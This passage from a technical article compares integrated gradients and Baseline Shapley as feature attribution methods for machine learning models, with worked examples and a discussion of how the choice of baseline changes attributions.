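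But the exponents depend on how someone chose to record the data. Suppose a model calculates the value of a square plot of land as side² × price per square metre. With a side of 2 and a price of 3, integrated gradients attributes 8 to the side and 4 to the price. If the database stores the plot's area, 4, instead of its side, the same model becomes area × price, and the attributions become 6 and 6.

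Baseline Shapley gives 6 and 6 both times, because replacing a plot's size with the baseline size has the same effect on the output however the database records sizes. Economists call this property ordinality. It extends affine scale invariance, which covers changes of unit and zero point, to any increasing transformation, including logarithms. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) note in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* that Sprumont proved it in 1998 for the cost-sharing counterpart of Baseline Shapley. The uneven split of x1¹⁰⁰ × x2 is therefore only as meaningful as the scale used to record x1.

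### When the two methods agree

When every exponent in a product is 1, dividing credit in proportion to the exponents is the same as dividing it equally. The methods therefore agree on multilinear functions, which are sums of such products, like 3 × x1 × x2 + x2 × x3. They also agree on additive functions, which are sums of functions of one feature each, because these have no interactions to divide.

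Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove that the two methods give the same attributions for every baseline and every input if and only if the model is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. Every quadratic model has this form, since x1² involves one feature and x1 × x2 is multilinear. The lowest-degree polynomial terms that make the methods disagree are cubic, such as x1² × x2.

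Sun and Sundararajan describe a firm that buys a good from abroad. Its spending is the amount it buys times the price in foreign currency times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, for a total of 130.5. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley both give 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, for a total of 86. The firm could use these figures to set bonuses for the departments that control the amount and the price.

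Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for multilinear functions, changing the features gradually along any monotone path gives the same attributions as switching them one at a time and taking some weighted average over the orders.

The two methods can also agree on other models for a particular baseline and input. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, rescale each feature to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. They show that the methods agree on any product that applies the same smooth function to each of its rescaled features, and on sums of such products. One example is x1² × x2² with a baseline of zero, where both features have the same exponent.

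This agreement can depend on the baseline. For x1² × x2² with baseline (1, 0) and input (2, 1), Baseline Shapley gives 1.5 and 2.5, while integrated gradients gives 1.17 and 2.83. Written in terms of the distances u1 and u2 from this baseline, the function contains the term 2 × u1 × u2², which has unequal exponents. A multilinear function stays multilinear when the baseline changes, so the two methods agree on it at every baseline.

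### The diagonal and the edges

With two features, the baseline and the explained input are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the two hybrid inputs are the other corners. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal from baseline to input, while baseline Shapley averages over the two shortest routes along the edges. With d features, the rectangle becomes a d-dimensional box with d! such routes, one for each order of the features.

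Both methods average over monotone paths from the baseline to the input. Baseline Shapley's paths follow the edges of the box between these two points, and only one feature changes on each edge. Integrating the model's slope along an edge gives the difference between its outputs at the two ends, so Baseline Shapley needs no gradients and depends only on the model's outputs at the corners.

The two methods meet if we cut the features into small steps. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's distance from the baseline into m equal steps, treat every step as a feature of its own, and calculate the Shapley value for all of them. Adding up the steps that belong to each original feature gives its attribution. For x1² × x2 at (2, 3), the result is 8 − 2/m for x1 and 4 + 2/m for x2:

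| Steps per feature | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| No limit (integrated gradients) | 8 | 4 |

In a random order of many small steps, both features almost always advance at about the same rate. The route then zigzags close to the diagonal, and if the model is smooth, the route's attributions approach those of integrated gradients.

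There is also a connection in the other direction. In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen (not the Owen who worked with Hama and Mase) showed how to turn any set function v into a multilinear function whose Aumann-Shapley attributions, and so its integrated gradients, are the Shapley values of v. The construction keeps each feature i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and averages v over the random sets that result:

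g(p1, ..., pd) = Σ v(S) × (product of pᵢ for features in S) × (product of 1 − pᵢ for features not in S)

The sum covers every set S of features. This function is the multilinear extension of v, and it equals v(S) when the probabilities are 1 for the features in S and 0 for the rest.

Integrated gradients, applied to g, moves all the probabilities together from 0 to 1. The slope for pᵢ is the average change in v when feature i joins a random set of the other features. When every probability is p, that set is S with probability p^|S| × (1 − p)^(d − |S| − 1). The average of this expression between p = 0 and p = 1 is |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!, which is the weight in the Shapley formula.

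For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), the extension is 125 × p1 + p2 + 90 × p1 × p2, and applying integrated gradients to it gives 170 for x1 and 46 for x2. Both methods can follow a diagonal, but they mix the baseline and the input differently. Halfway along, integrated gradients on the original model uses a single input in which every feature is halfway from its baseline to its actual value. At the same point, Owen's version independently gives each feature either its actual value or its baseline value, with equal probability.

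Schut and colleagues connect the methods in a third way. They put the features in a random order, divide them into blocks, and move one block at a time in a straight line from its baseline values to its actual values. Averaging the attributions over all orders gives Baseline Shapley when each block contains one feature, and integrated gradients when a single block contains every feature. They prove that, for any block size, the averaged attributions satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, implementation invariance and both sensitivity axioms. Both methods therefore satisfy all eight axioms, which can't be used to choose between them.

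They also compared the methods on a trained network, a small classifier for Fashion MNIST (28 × 28 pixel pictures of clothing). They estimated Baseline Shapley for 40 images, using 10,000 random orders for each. With the same number of orders, attributions from eight or more blocks were very close to these estimates. With a single block, which is integrated gradients estimated from random points on the line, the relative squared error stayed above 1.1. A map of zeros would have an error of exactly 1, so by this measure it would be closer to Baseline Shapley than integrated gradients was.

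Moving 98 pixels at once gives results close to moving one at a time but far from moving all 784 together. This is probably because, with eight blocks, seven-eighths of the pixels are at either their actual or their baseline value at any moment, so the images in between are almost hybrid inputs.

Occlusion measures only the last edge of a path from the baseline to the explained input. The last edges for different features all end at that input, so they cannot form a single path, and occlusion gives every feature in a group the whole interaction. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), it attributes 125 + 90 = 215 to x1 and 1 + 90 = 91 to x2. The total is 306 instead of 216, so occlusion violates completeness and cannot be an average over paths, since any such average would satisfy it.

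### Different models with the same attributions

Changing a model away from the corners has no effect on Baseline Shapley, and changing it away from the diagonal has no effect on integrated gradients. The table shows this for the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero:

| Model | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| x1 × x2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x1 × x2 + 6 × x1 × (1 − x1) × x2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
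| 0 for every input | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| x1 × (x1 − x2)² | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |

In the second row, the added term is zero whenever x1 is 0 or 1, so it is zero at every corner. It expands to 6 × x1 × x2 − 6 × x1² × x2. Under integrated gradients, the first part gives each feature 3. The second contributes −4 to x1's attribution and −2 to x2's, for totals of −1 and 1. If the 6 were 600, integrated gradients would give −99.5 and 100.5 for the whole model, and Baseline Shapley would still give 0.5 and 0.5.

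The negative attribution for x1 accurately describes what happens along the diagonal. The output climbs to about 1.41 and then falls back to 1, because raising x1 beyond 7/12 lowers the output. By that point x2 is larger, which magnifies the effect of x1, so x1's negative contribution outweighs its earlier positive one. But the −0.5 doesn't mean that the output would be higher without x1, since setting x1 to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0.

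The model in the last row could be part of a fraud check that compares the income on an application, x1, with the income in tax records, x2. The two figures match at (1, 1), and the output is zero, as it is at the baseline. They match everywhere on the diagonal between these points, where both slopes are zero, so integrated gradients attributes nothing to either figure. Baseline Shapley also uses the corner (1, 0), where the mismatch raises the output to 1. It gives 0.5 to income on the application, because changing that figure alone creates a mismatch, and −0.5 to income in the tax records, because changing that figure can remove one. Unlike the zeros from integrated gradients, these attributions show that the model compares the two figures.

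### When a feature's value rises

Suppose a bank lends the smaller of x1, the loan an applicant's income supports, and x2, the loan their deposit supports. The model is min(x1, x2), in units of $100,000. An applicant has x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, so the bank offers 1. After a promotion, x1 rises to 4 and the bank offers 3.

| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
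| (4, 3) | 3 | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Integrated gradients attributes the whole loan to whichever amount is smaller, because that amount is smaller all along the line from zero. The promotion therefore lowers the attribution for income from 1 to 0, although only income changed and the loan tripled.

This violates demand monotonicity. For models, the axiom says that if the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature in the explained input, with everything else fixed, must not lower its attribution. Baseline Shapley always satisfies it. The method averages differences, each of which is the output with the feature at its actual value minus the output with the feature at its baseline value, and raising the actual value cannot lower the first output.

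Integrated gradients satisfies demand monotonicity on many models. Sun and Sundararajan point out that it does so for convex functions, and it is enough that the feature's slope never falls as the feature rises. The minimum function fails this condition because the slope for x1 drops from 1 to 0 when x1 overtakes x2. Slopes also fall with diminishing returns and saturation, which are common in neural networks, so the result for convex functions is of limited use there.

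Integrated gradients instead satisfies proportionality, which Baseline Shapley violates. No method can satisfy both axioms together with completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies these four and proportionality, and the loan example shows that it violates the other axiom.

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, they discussed the minimum of x1 and x2 at (1, 3) and called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Sundararajan and Najmi used the input (5, 1), where integrated gradients attributes 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. They reported Baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, and explained the negative value by saying that x2 tries to lower the minimum. But the definition of Baseline Shapley gives 0.5 to each feature. Neither attribution can be negative here,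 because raising either feature from its baseline value never lowers the minimum.

The uniqueness result for Baseline Shapley also relies on demand monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi derive the result from Friedman and Moulin's work on cost sharing, as they do their result for integrated gradients, and it has the same gaps. For smooth models, adding completeness and non-decreasing positivity should close those gaps by the same steps that repaired the result on path methods. Schut and colleagues leave the extension to ReLU networks for future work because the cost-sharing theorem assumes smooth, non-decreasing functions.

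### Which division suits which question

For the loan in the first row of the table, integrated gradients attributes 1 to income and 0 to the deposit. This suits an applicant who wants to know what is limiting the loan, because raising the income would increase it and raising the deposit would not. Baseline Shapley reflects that the bank would lend nothing if either the income or the deposit were missing. Its attributions are also safer to compare between applicants or over time, because a higher income can't reduce income's attribution in a model where raising income never reduces the loan.

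Integrated gradients has an advantage when several features are parts of one total. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) defends proportionality with the example of three equal electric currents that produce heat in proportion to the square of their sum. Each current should get a third of the heat, and combining two of them should not change the share of the other. Because the model is quadratic, Baseline Shapley also gives that other current a third of the heat, so this example does not distinguish the two methods.

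Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley can give different attributions for a cubic function when features are merged. For (x1 + x2 + x3)³ at (1, 1, 1), both methods attribute 9 of the 27 to each feature. If someone merges x1 and x2 into a single feature with a value of 2, integrated gradients attributes 18 to the merged feature and still attributes 9 to x3, while Baseline Shapley attributes 17 and 10. A lender whose model uses the cube of total debt could therefore change the Baseline Shapley attribution for a student loan by storing two credit card balances in one column instead of two.

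Integrated gradients has the opposite problem when a feature's scale is arbitrary, as in the example of the plot's side and area. So integrated gradients seems better suited to amounts that add up on a natural scale, such as money, and Baseline Shapley to features that are either present or absent, or that could equally have been recorded on a different scale.

Averaging over the orders in which features are added can also hide effects that cancel. Shanbhag and colleagues compare the methods on the absolute difference |x1 − x2| at (1, 2) with a baseline of zero. Baseline Shapley attributes 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, while integrated gradients attributes −1 and 2. The Shapley value of 0 for x1 is the average of +1, when x1 is added first and raises the output from 0 to 1, and −1, when it is added second and lowers the output from 2 to 1. The −1 is more useful to someone who wants to know the effect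 of x1 given the actual value of x2, and occlusion also gives −1 for x1.

A method can also report an interaction separately instead of dividing it among the features. The Shapley-Taylor interaction index, one of the methods that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn analyse, scores groups of features as well as single ones. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), it can report 125 for x1, 1 for x2 and 90 for the pair. Similarly, when investment analysts compare a portfolio with a benchmark, they report the effect of putting different amounts into each asset class, the effect of earning different returns within it, and a remainder for the two together.

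Sun and Sundararajan consider this remainder uninformative and prefer to divide it between the inputs. Both methods split it equally here because amount times return is multilinear. But the size of an interaction is useful because it measures how much of the output can't be credited to one input alone. In the cube example this is 90 out of 216, or 42%, which can't be seen from either pair of attributions (180 and 36, or 170 and 46).

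### Computing cost

Computing time alone often determines the choice of method. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single random order takes about 10,000 runs of the network. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Each gradient takes longer to compute than an output, but integrated gradients is still much faster overall.

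Schut and colleagues measured the times on one graphics card for two ImageNet classifiers, with each colour value of each pixel as a separate feature:

| Calculation | ResNet50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient at a point on the line | 0.02 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| One random order in eight blocks | 0.23 seconds | 0.28 seconds |
| One random order, one feature at a time | 696 seconds | 6,064 seconds |

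At these speeds, integrated gradients with 256 points takes about five seconds per image on ResNet50, while a thousand random orders for Baseline Shapley would take about eight days. With eight blocks, the 1,024 orders that Schut and colleagues used take about four minutes. An approximation to Baseline Shapley is therefore now feasible for large images, though it is still much slower than integrated gradients.

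For a loan application with ten features, an exact Baseline Shapley calculation needs only 1,024 runs of the model. Most models can do this quickly, so computing time is a poor reason to prefer integrated gradients in this case. For images, grouping pixels into a few dozen regions also makes Baseline Shapley much faster to estimate, but the method then attributes the output to regions instead of pixels.

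For multilinear models, integrated gradients provides the Shapley value with little computation. If no term multiplies more than k features, the slopes along the line are polynomials of degree at most k − 1, so Gaussian quadrature, a standard integration rule, gives the exact integral from k/2 well-chosen points, rounded up. Two gradients are enough for the firm's spending on imports. Ten are enough for a product of 20 features, for which the Shapley formula takes over a million runs of the model.

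Hama and colleagues use the same idea where the set function is only approximately multilinear. They start from cohort Shapley, a form of conditional removal in which v(S) is the average output for the data rows that resemble the explained input on every feature in S. They reduce the weight of dissimilar rows gradually, instead of dropping them all at once, and apply integrated gradients to the weighted average. This average is a ratio of two multilinear functions. Hama and colleagues prove that with many features it is very nearly multilinear over most of the box, provided each of the other rows differs from the explained input on a large enough share of the features.

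The method's computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows times the number of features, instead of doubling with each added feature. In a test that inserts and deletes features in order of attribution, it ranked features almost as well as the exact calculation on electron-collision data with 16 features. On a chemistry problem with 1,024 features, where the exact calculation is impossible, it scored much higher on the same test than estimates from random sampling.

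## What the baseline means and how much it changes the result

The axioms behind integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley don't determine which baseline to use, because both methods satisfy them for every baseline. Completeness, for example, requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − f(x') for any baseline x'.

But the attributions themselves can change completely. The table continues the example of x1² × x2 at (2, 3), with the attributions for x1 and x2 in each cell:

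| Baseline | Output at baseline | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 8 and 4 | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 6.33 and 4.67 | 6 and 5 | 11 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 and 12 | 0 and 12 | 12 |
| (3, 1) | 9 | −9.67 and 12.67 | −10 and 13 | 3 |

In the second row, the line from baseline to input is (1 + α, 1 + 2α). Along it, the slope for x1 averages 6.33 and x1 changes by 1, while the slope for x2 averages 2.33 and x2 changes by 2. For Baseline Shapley, switching x1 to its actual value adds 3 if x1 is switched first and 9 if it is switched second, for an average of 6. Switching x2 adds 2 or 8, for an average of 5.

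The baseline matters much more than the method in this example. The two methods never differ by more than 2 within a row, while the integrated gradients attribution for x1 ranges from −9.67 to 8 across rows.

### Three meanings of a baseline

A baseline can represent missing information, a neutral output or a case chosen for contrast. People often use a black image as if it were all three, but these meanings sometimes conflict.

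Missing information is the hardest thing for a baseline to represent, because any replacement value can have a meaning of its own. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a health model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A baseline of zero would then represent a fatal condition, not an unknown measurement. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, it would also get an attribution of zero, because integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by xᵢ − x'ᵢ.

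Because of the same factor, the method gives zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline's colour. With a black baseline, integrated gradients does not highlight the black parts of a killer whale, even if the network uses them to recognise the whale. A white baseline has the same problem with the white parts. Baseline Shapley and occlusion share this limitation, since replacing a black pixel with a black pixel changes nothing. By completeness, the other pixels then receive the whole change in output, just as x2 gets all 12 in the third row of the table.

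Giving a black pixel zero attribution is right if someone asks how the picture's differences from black raised the score, but it can be wrong if they ask which parts of the picture the network used.

In the second meaning, the baseline is an input that gives a neutral output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, recommended a baseline where the model's score is near zero, so that the attributions explain nearly the whole output. Izzo and colleagues later proposed a baseline on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class.

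However, many inputs can have the same neutral output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, give the example of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. They warn that choosing any one of these could bias the attributions. In fact the choice makes no difference here, because completeness gives the only feature the full output each time. It does matter with several features. The rejected loan applicant from the first section, with an income of $40,000, three years of history and $50,000 of debt, scored 25. All three baselines below score exactly 40, the pass mark:

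| Baseline applicant | Income | History | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 income, 8 years, $40,000 debt | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| $40,000 income, 3 years, $20,000 debt | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| $65,000 income, 3 years, $50,000 debt | −15 | 0 | 0 |

Each baseline gives a different main reason for the rejection.

A neutral output also doesn't guarantee a neutral input. Suppose someone makes tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a butterfly until the network's butterfly score falls to zero. The altered photograph, known as an adversarial example, still shows a butterfly. If it serves as the baseline for the original photograph, the attributions describe only the invisible changes. In a linear model with 10,000 pixels and a slope of 0.1 for each, lowering every pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by 10. Every pixel then gets an attribution of 0.001, so the heatmap is uniform regardless of where the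 butterfly is.

The third meaning is a contrast case. For a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to do about it, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features nobody can change, such as age. Age then gets zero attribution, as the black parts of the whale did, but here the zero is useful because it limits the explanation to what the applicant can act on.

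But this zero does not mean that the model ignores age. With this baseline, age would get zero even if the lender would have approved a younger applicant with the same finances. Someone checking for age discrimination needs a baseline with a different age.

### Common baselines and their faults

| Baseline | How to make it | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | Set every feature to zero | Zero may have a meaning of its own, and black pixels get no credit |
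| Average | Use each feature's mean over the data | The combination may never occur, and average values get no credit |
| Blur | Smooth the image being explained | Favours fine detail, because blurring barely changes plain areas |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel to the far end of its range | Carries a lot of information about the original image |
| Uniform noise | Draw each value at random from its range | Some pixels match the original by chance and get no credit |
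| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the explained input | Still resembles the input if the noise is weak |
| Training example | Pick a real input | Has content of its own, which affects the attributions |

As with the lender's records, the meaning of zero depends on how the data is prepared. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, study a network that predicts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations used in weather science as a standard example of chaos. In the original units, zero is a state that the system never visits in its long-run motion. Standardising the data, which includes subtracting each variable's mean, makes zero the average state. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, describe a similar problem with categories recorded as 0, 1, 2 or 3, where zero is simply the first category.

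An average baseline avoids the extreme values of a zero baseline but can be just as unrealistic. Higgs and colleagues warn that a system with many variables may never reach its mean state. For example, the average applicant in a loan database might own 0.6 houses.

The maximum distance baseline was meant to fix colour blindness, where pixels that match the baseline get no attribution. It gives each pixel the baseline value furthest from its own, so no pixel can match. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.9 gets a baseline of 0, and a pixel of 0.2 gets a baseline of 1. The result is a crude negative of the photograph, in which the object may still be easy to recognise. For tabular data, the baseline is the record furthest from the one being explained, and this baseline may be an outlier.

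Blurring has a different problem in tables, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated. Haug and colleagues worked around this by shuffling the columns 1,000 times and averaging the blurred results.

Language models have no obvious equivalent of a black image. Many researchers use embeddings of zero, as *DBR* (2025) does to find words that a classifier relies on as shortcuts. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the reference for its own attribution method, which is meant to show how masking chosen words in the prompt changes the log-probability of a fixed part of the response.

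An end-of-sequence token isn't necessarily neutral just because it appears in the model's training data. *Jacobian Scopes* avoids replacing deleted words with such tokens because they can act as attention sinks, which draw much of a model's attention regardless of the text. This precaution is limited for the Qwen models, because the padding token the paper uses for them is also their end-of-text token.

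### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is convincing, one can draw many baselines x' from a distribution D and average their integrated gradients. The integral in each attribution is itself an average over values of α drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so both averages can go into one expression:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x'))]

This is expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced. To estimate it, software repeatedly draws a baseline and a value of α, calculates the product in the brackets, and averages the results. Each draw needs one gradient, instead of a full integral for every baseline. However, the estimate varies with both the baseline and the position on the line, so it needs more samples than integrated gradients with one fixed baseline.

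Expected gradients satisfies a version of completeness. The attributions for each baseline add up to f(x) − f(x'), so their averages add up to f(x) − E[f(x')], the output at the explained input minus the average output over the baselines. In the example of x1² × x2, averaging over the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives 7.17 for x1 and 4.33 for x2. The total is 11.5, which is 12 minus the average baseline output of 0.5.

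Averaging the attributions can give a different result from averaging the baselines first. A single baseline at (0.5, 0.5) gives attributions of 7.5 and 4.38. The two procedures always agree for linear models, where a feature's expected gradients attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average in D.

This also limits how well expected gradients corrects blindness to the baseline. With training images as baselines, a black pixel can get credit from the images that are not black at that point. In a linear model, though, positive and negative contributions cancel for any feature that is exactly average, so the blind spot moves from black to the average. Higgs and colleagues consider low attributions for near-average values appropriate, because such values do little to distinguish a prediction from the average prediction.

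Someone must still choose D, and the training data is a natural choice because it shows what values a feature might have had. *XU-RS* uses training prompts to explain how uncertain a language model is about its answers. It uses 256 prompts and 512 draws for one model, and for another it averages the results from three collections of 1,024 prompts each. But a bank could draw its baselines from all applicants or only from those it accepted, and the earlier Lending Club example showed that these can give different explanations. Baseline Shapley with marginal removal requires the same choice.

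#### The link to SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad makes heatmaps less noisy by averaging the gradient over many copies of an image with random noise added. One version also multiplies each gradient by the noisy image. Expected gradients looks similar if its baselines are noisy copies of the input, x' = x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ. Then x − x' is −ε, and the points on the line are x + (1 − α)ε:

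- Expected gradients: E[−εᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + (1 − α)ε)]
- SmoothGrad times input: E[(xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + ε)]

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* leaves out the minus sign and calls the two methods quite similar. Both average gradients at noisy copies of the input, but they add different amounts of noise and multiply the gradients by different quantities.

When its baselines are the input plus zero-mean noise, expected gradients can give very different attributions from SmoothGrad times input. For a linear model, SmoothGrad times input gives each feature its coefficient times its value, while expected gradients gives every feature zero because the noise averages out. For f(x) = x², expected gradients gives −σ² at every x, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With these baselines, it measures how the output curves near the input rather than what the features contributed.

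The heatmaps may still look alike in practice. In a linear model, each pixel's sampling error is proportional to the size of its slope, and people usually plot absolute values. A heatmap that looks like a smoothed gradient could therefore be mostly sampling error.

#### Other ways to combine baselines

*FRInGe* (2026) describes several other attempts to reduce the dependence on one baseline, including specially built sets of baselines and weighted references. Liu and colleagues build their baselines from hybrid inputs, switching whole patches of an image at a time. This connects integrated gradients to the Shapley value, but someone still has to choose what replaces the missing patches.

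*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the line between a starting baseline and the input. It proves that this average equals a single integral in which slopes nearer the input count for more. Drawing the baselines evenly gives the slope at position α a weight of α, so the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output along the line. For x1² × x2 with a starting baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 6 and 3, compared with 8 and 4 for ordinary integrated gradients.

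Kamalov and colleagues show that this reduces the variance from random noise in the gradients to a third. But it also shrinks the attributions, by half in a linear model. Halving ordinary integrated gradients would reduce the variance to a quarter, so for linear models the new attributions are noisier relative to their size. They also keep the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so with a black starting baseline, black pixels still get zero attribution.

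### Measurements of baseline sensitivity

In an early comparison on tabular data, Haug and colleagues tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two forms of SHAP with six kinds of baseline. They used five datasets, including credit card fraud, spam emails and criminal reoffending. For each combination, they replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the model's F1 score fell. A larger fall suggests a better ranking.

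All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best everywhere. Constant values, blurred inputs, Gaussian noise and averages from the training data usually did well. Uniform noise and maximum distance often did no better than a random baseline. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well.

These results partly conflict with those for images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports a similar test on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, in which uniform noise and training images did better than most other baselines. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise imitates varied tabular data poorly. Their good results with constant baselines also call for caution, because they had standardised the continuous features, so a constant of zero was the average.

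More recent work on images finds that the baseline can matter as much as the method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet18. The DiffID score is higher if the output rises quickly when the top-ranked pixels are added and falls quickly when they are removed:

| Method | Black baseline | Average colour | Blurred image |
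|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The new spectral method scores more than twice as high as ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline, but only slightly higher with a blurred one. Guided integrated gradients scores higher than the ordinary method with the first two baselines and lower with the third. Testing only black baselines would therefore greatly overstate the advantage of changing the path. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that scores in tests of this kind also depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

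The best baseline for one network may be a poor choice for another. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested twelve baselines on two image classifiers, ResNet101 and EVA-02. They measured the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the object in the picture. Compared with a black baseline, uniform noise reduced the overlap by 31% on EVA-02 but gave the highest overlap of the twelve on ResNet101. Gaussian noise reduced it by three-quarters on EVA-02 and barely changed it on ResNet101.

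Myana and colleagues found that black, white and other constant-colour baselines gave similar overlaps on both networks. They tested their own variant of integrated gradients, which divides each change in output according to the squared slopes and does not multiply by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. Ordinary integrated gradients may be more sensitive to the choice of colour, because that multiplication is the usual cause of colour blindness.

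For text, the measured effect of the baseline can be much smaller. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compared four baselines on a RoBERTa model that measures how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The comparison used 4,735 short texts, including tweets and film review sentences. It tested how much the output changed when the top-ranked words were removed, and how well those words alone preserved it. Zero, padding and average embeddings did about equally well, and the mask token was slightly but consistently worse.

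This result is a problem for the argument that a mask is the natural baseline for a model that saw masks in training, because RoBERTa saw them too. Later training for the agency task may have weakened the mask's meaning as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the argument for a model whose main training task was to fill in masks, so its case may be stronger. The RoBERTa result also concerns rankings of words, and baselines that rank words similarly can still give them different amounts of credit.

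Different baselines can also make methods seem to disagree. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) concludes from simulations that differences between methods come mainly from their baselines. But its simulated data had no interactions between features, so integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley were unlikely to differ much with the same baseline. Higgs and colleagues provide stronger evidence because the variables in their weather system interact, yet integrated gradients and the Shapley value gave similar results when both used the average state as the baseline.

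### Is an explicit baseline an advantage?

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that the dependence on the baseline is useful because it lets scientists ask different questions about one prediction. They trained a network to estimate the underlying global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures, ignoring natural variation such as El Niño. For a simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction with four baselines:

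| Baseline | Network's output | Total to explain | Main regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Tropics and mid-latitudes, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

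The first row explains why the Earth is not at freezing point, which has little to do with climate change. The second shows which regions the network used to distinguish 2022 from the cooler nineteenth century. The Himalayas, which matter little in the first row, matter a lot in the second. The third baseline contains a strong El Niño pattern that the attributions do not highlight. This suggests that the network had learned to ignore natural variation, which a zero baseline could not have tested as directly.

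Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps for each baseline, probably because the network was small and the task nearly linear. Comparing their maps would have been misleading if the two methods had used different baselines.

Some methods, such as gradient times input and the usual forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, have a built-in baseline of zero. Higgs and colleagues therefore see an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, since it makes clear what the input is being compared with.

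This argument works well for climate scientists who choose 1850–1880 because they want to know about warming since then. It is weaker for someone who accepts the software's default. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the default baseline of Captum, a popular attribution library, for integrated gradients. For a related method, it replaced every word with token 0, which represents different things in different models. These choices are reproducible, but they don't correspond to a question a reader would naturally ask. Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscience papers typically did not discuss the baseline.

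They also suggest that one uninformative baseline is enough for classification, because the classes already provide the contrast. The ResNet18 results count against this, since the score for integrated gradients nearly doubled when a blurred image replaced a black one, even though the classes stayed the same. Choosing a class selects the output to explain, but the input is still compared with the baseline.

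An explicit baseline also lets people choose the explanation they want. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* warns that people could use it to make particular features look important. In the earlier loan example, a lender could blame the rejection entirely on debt or entirely on income, and both explanations would satisfy every axiom.

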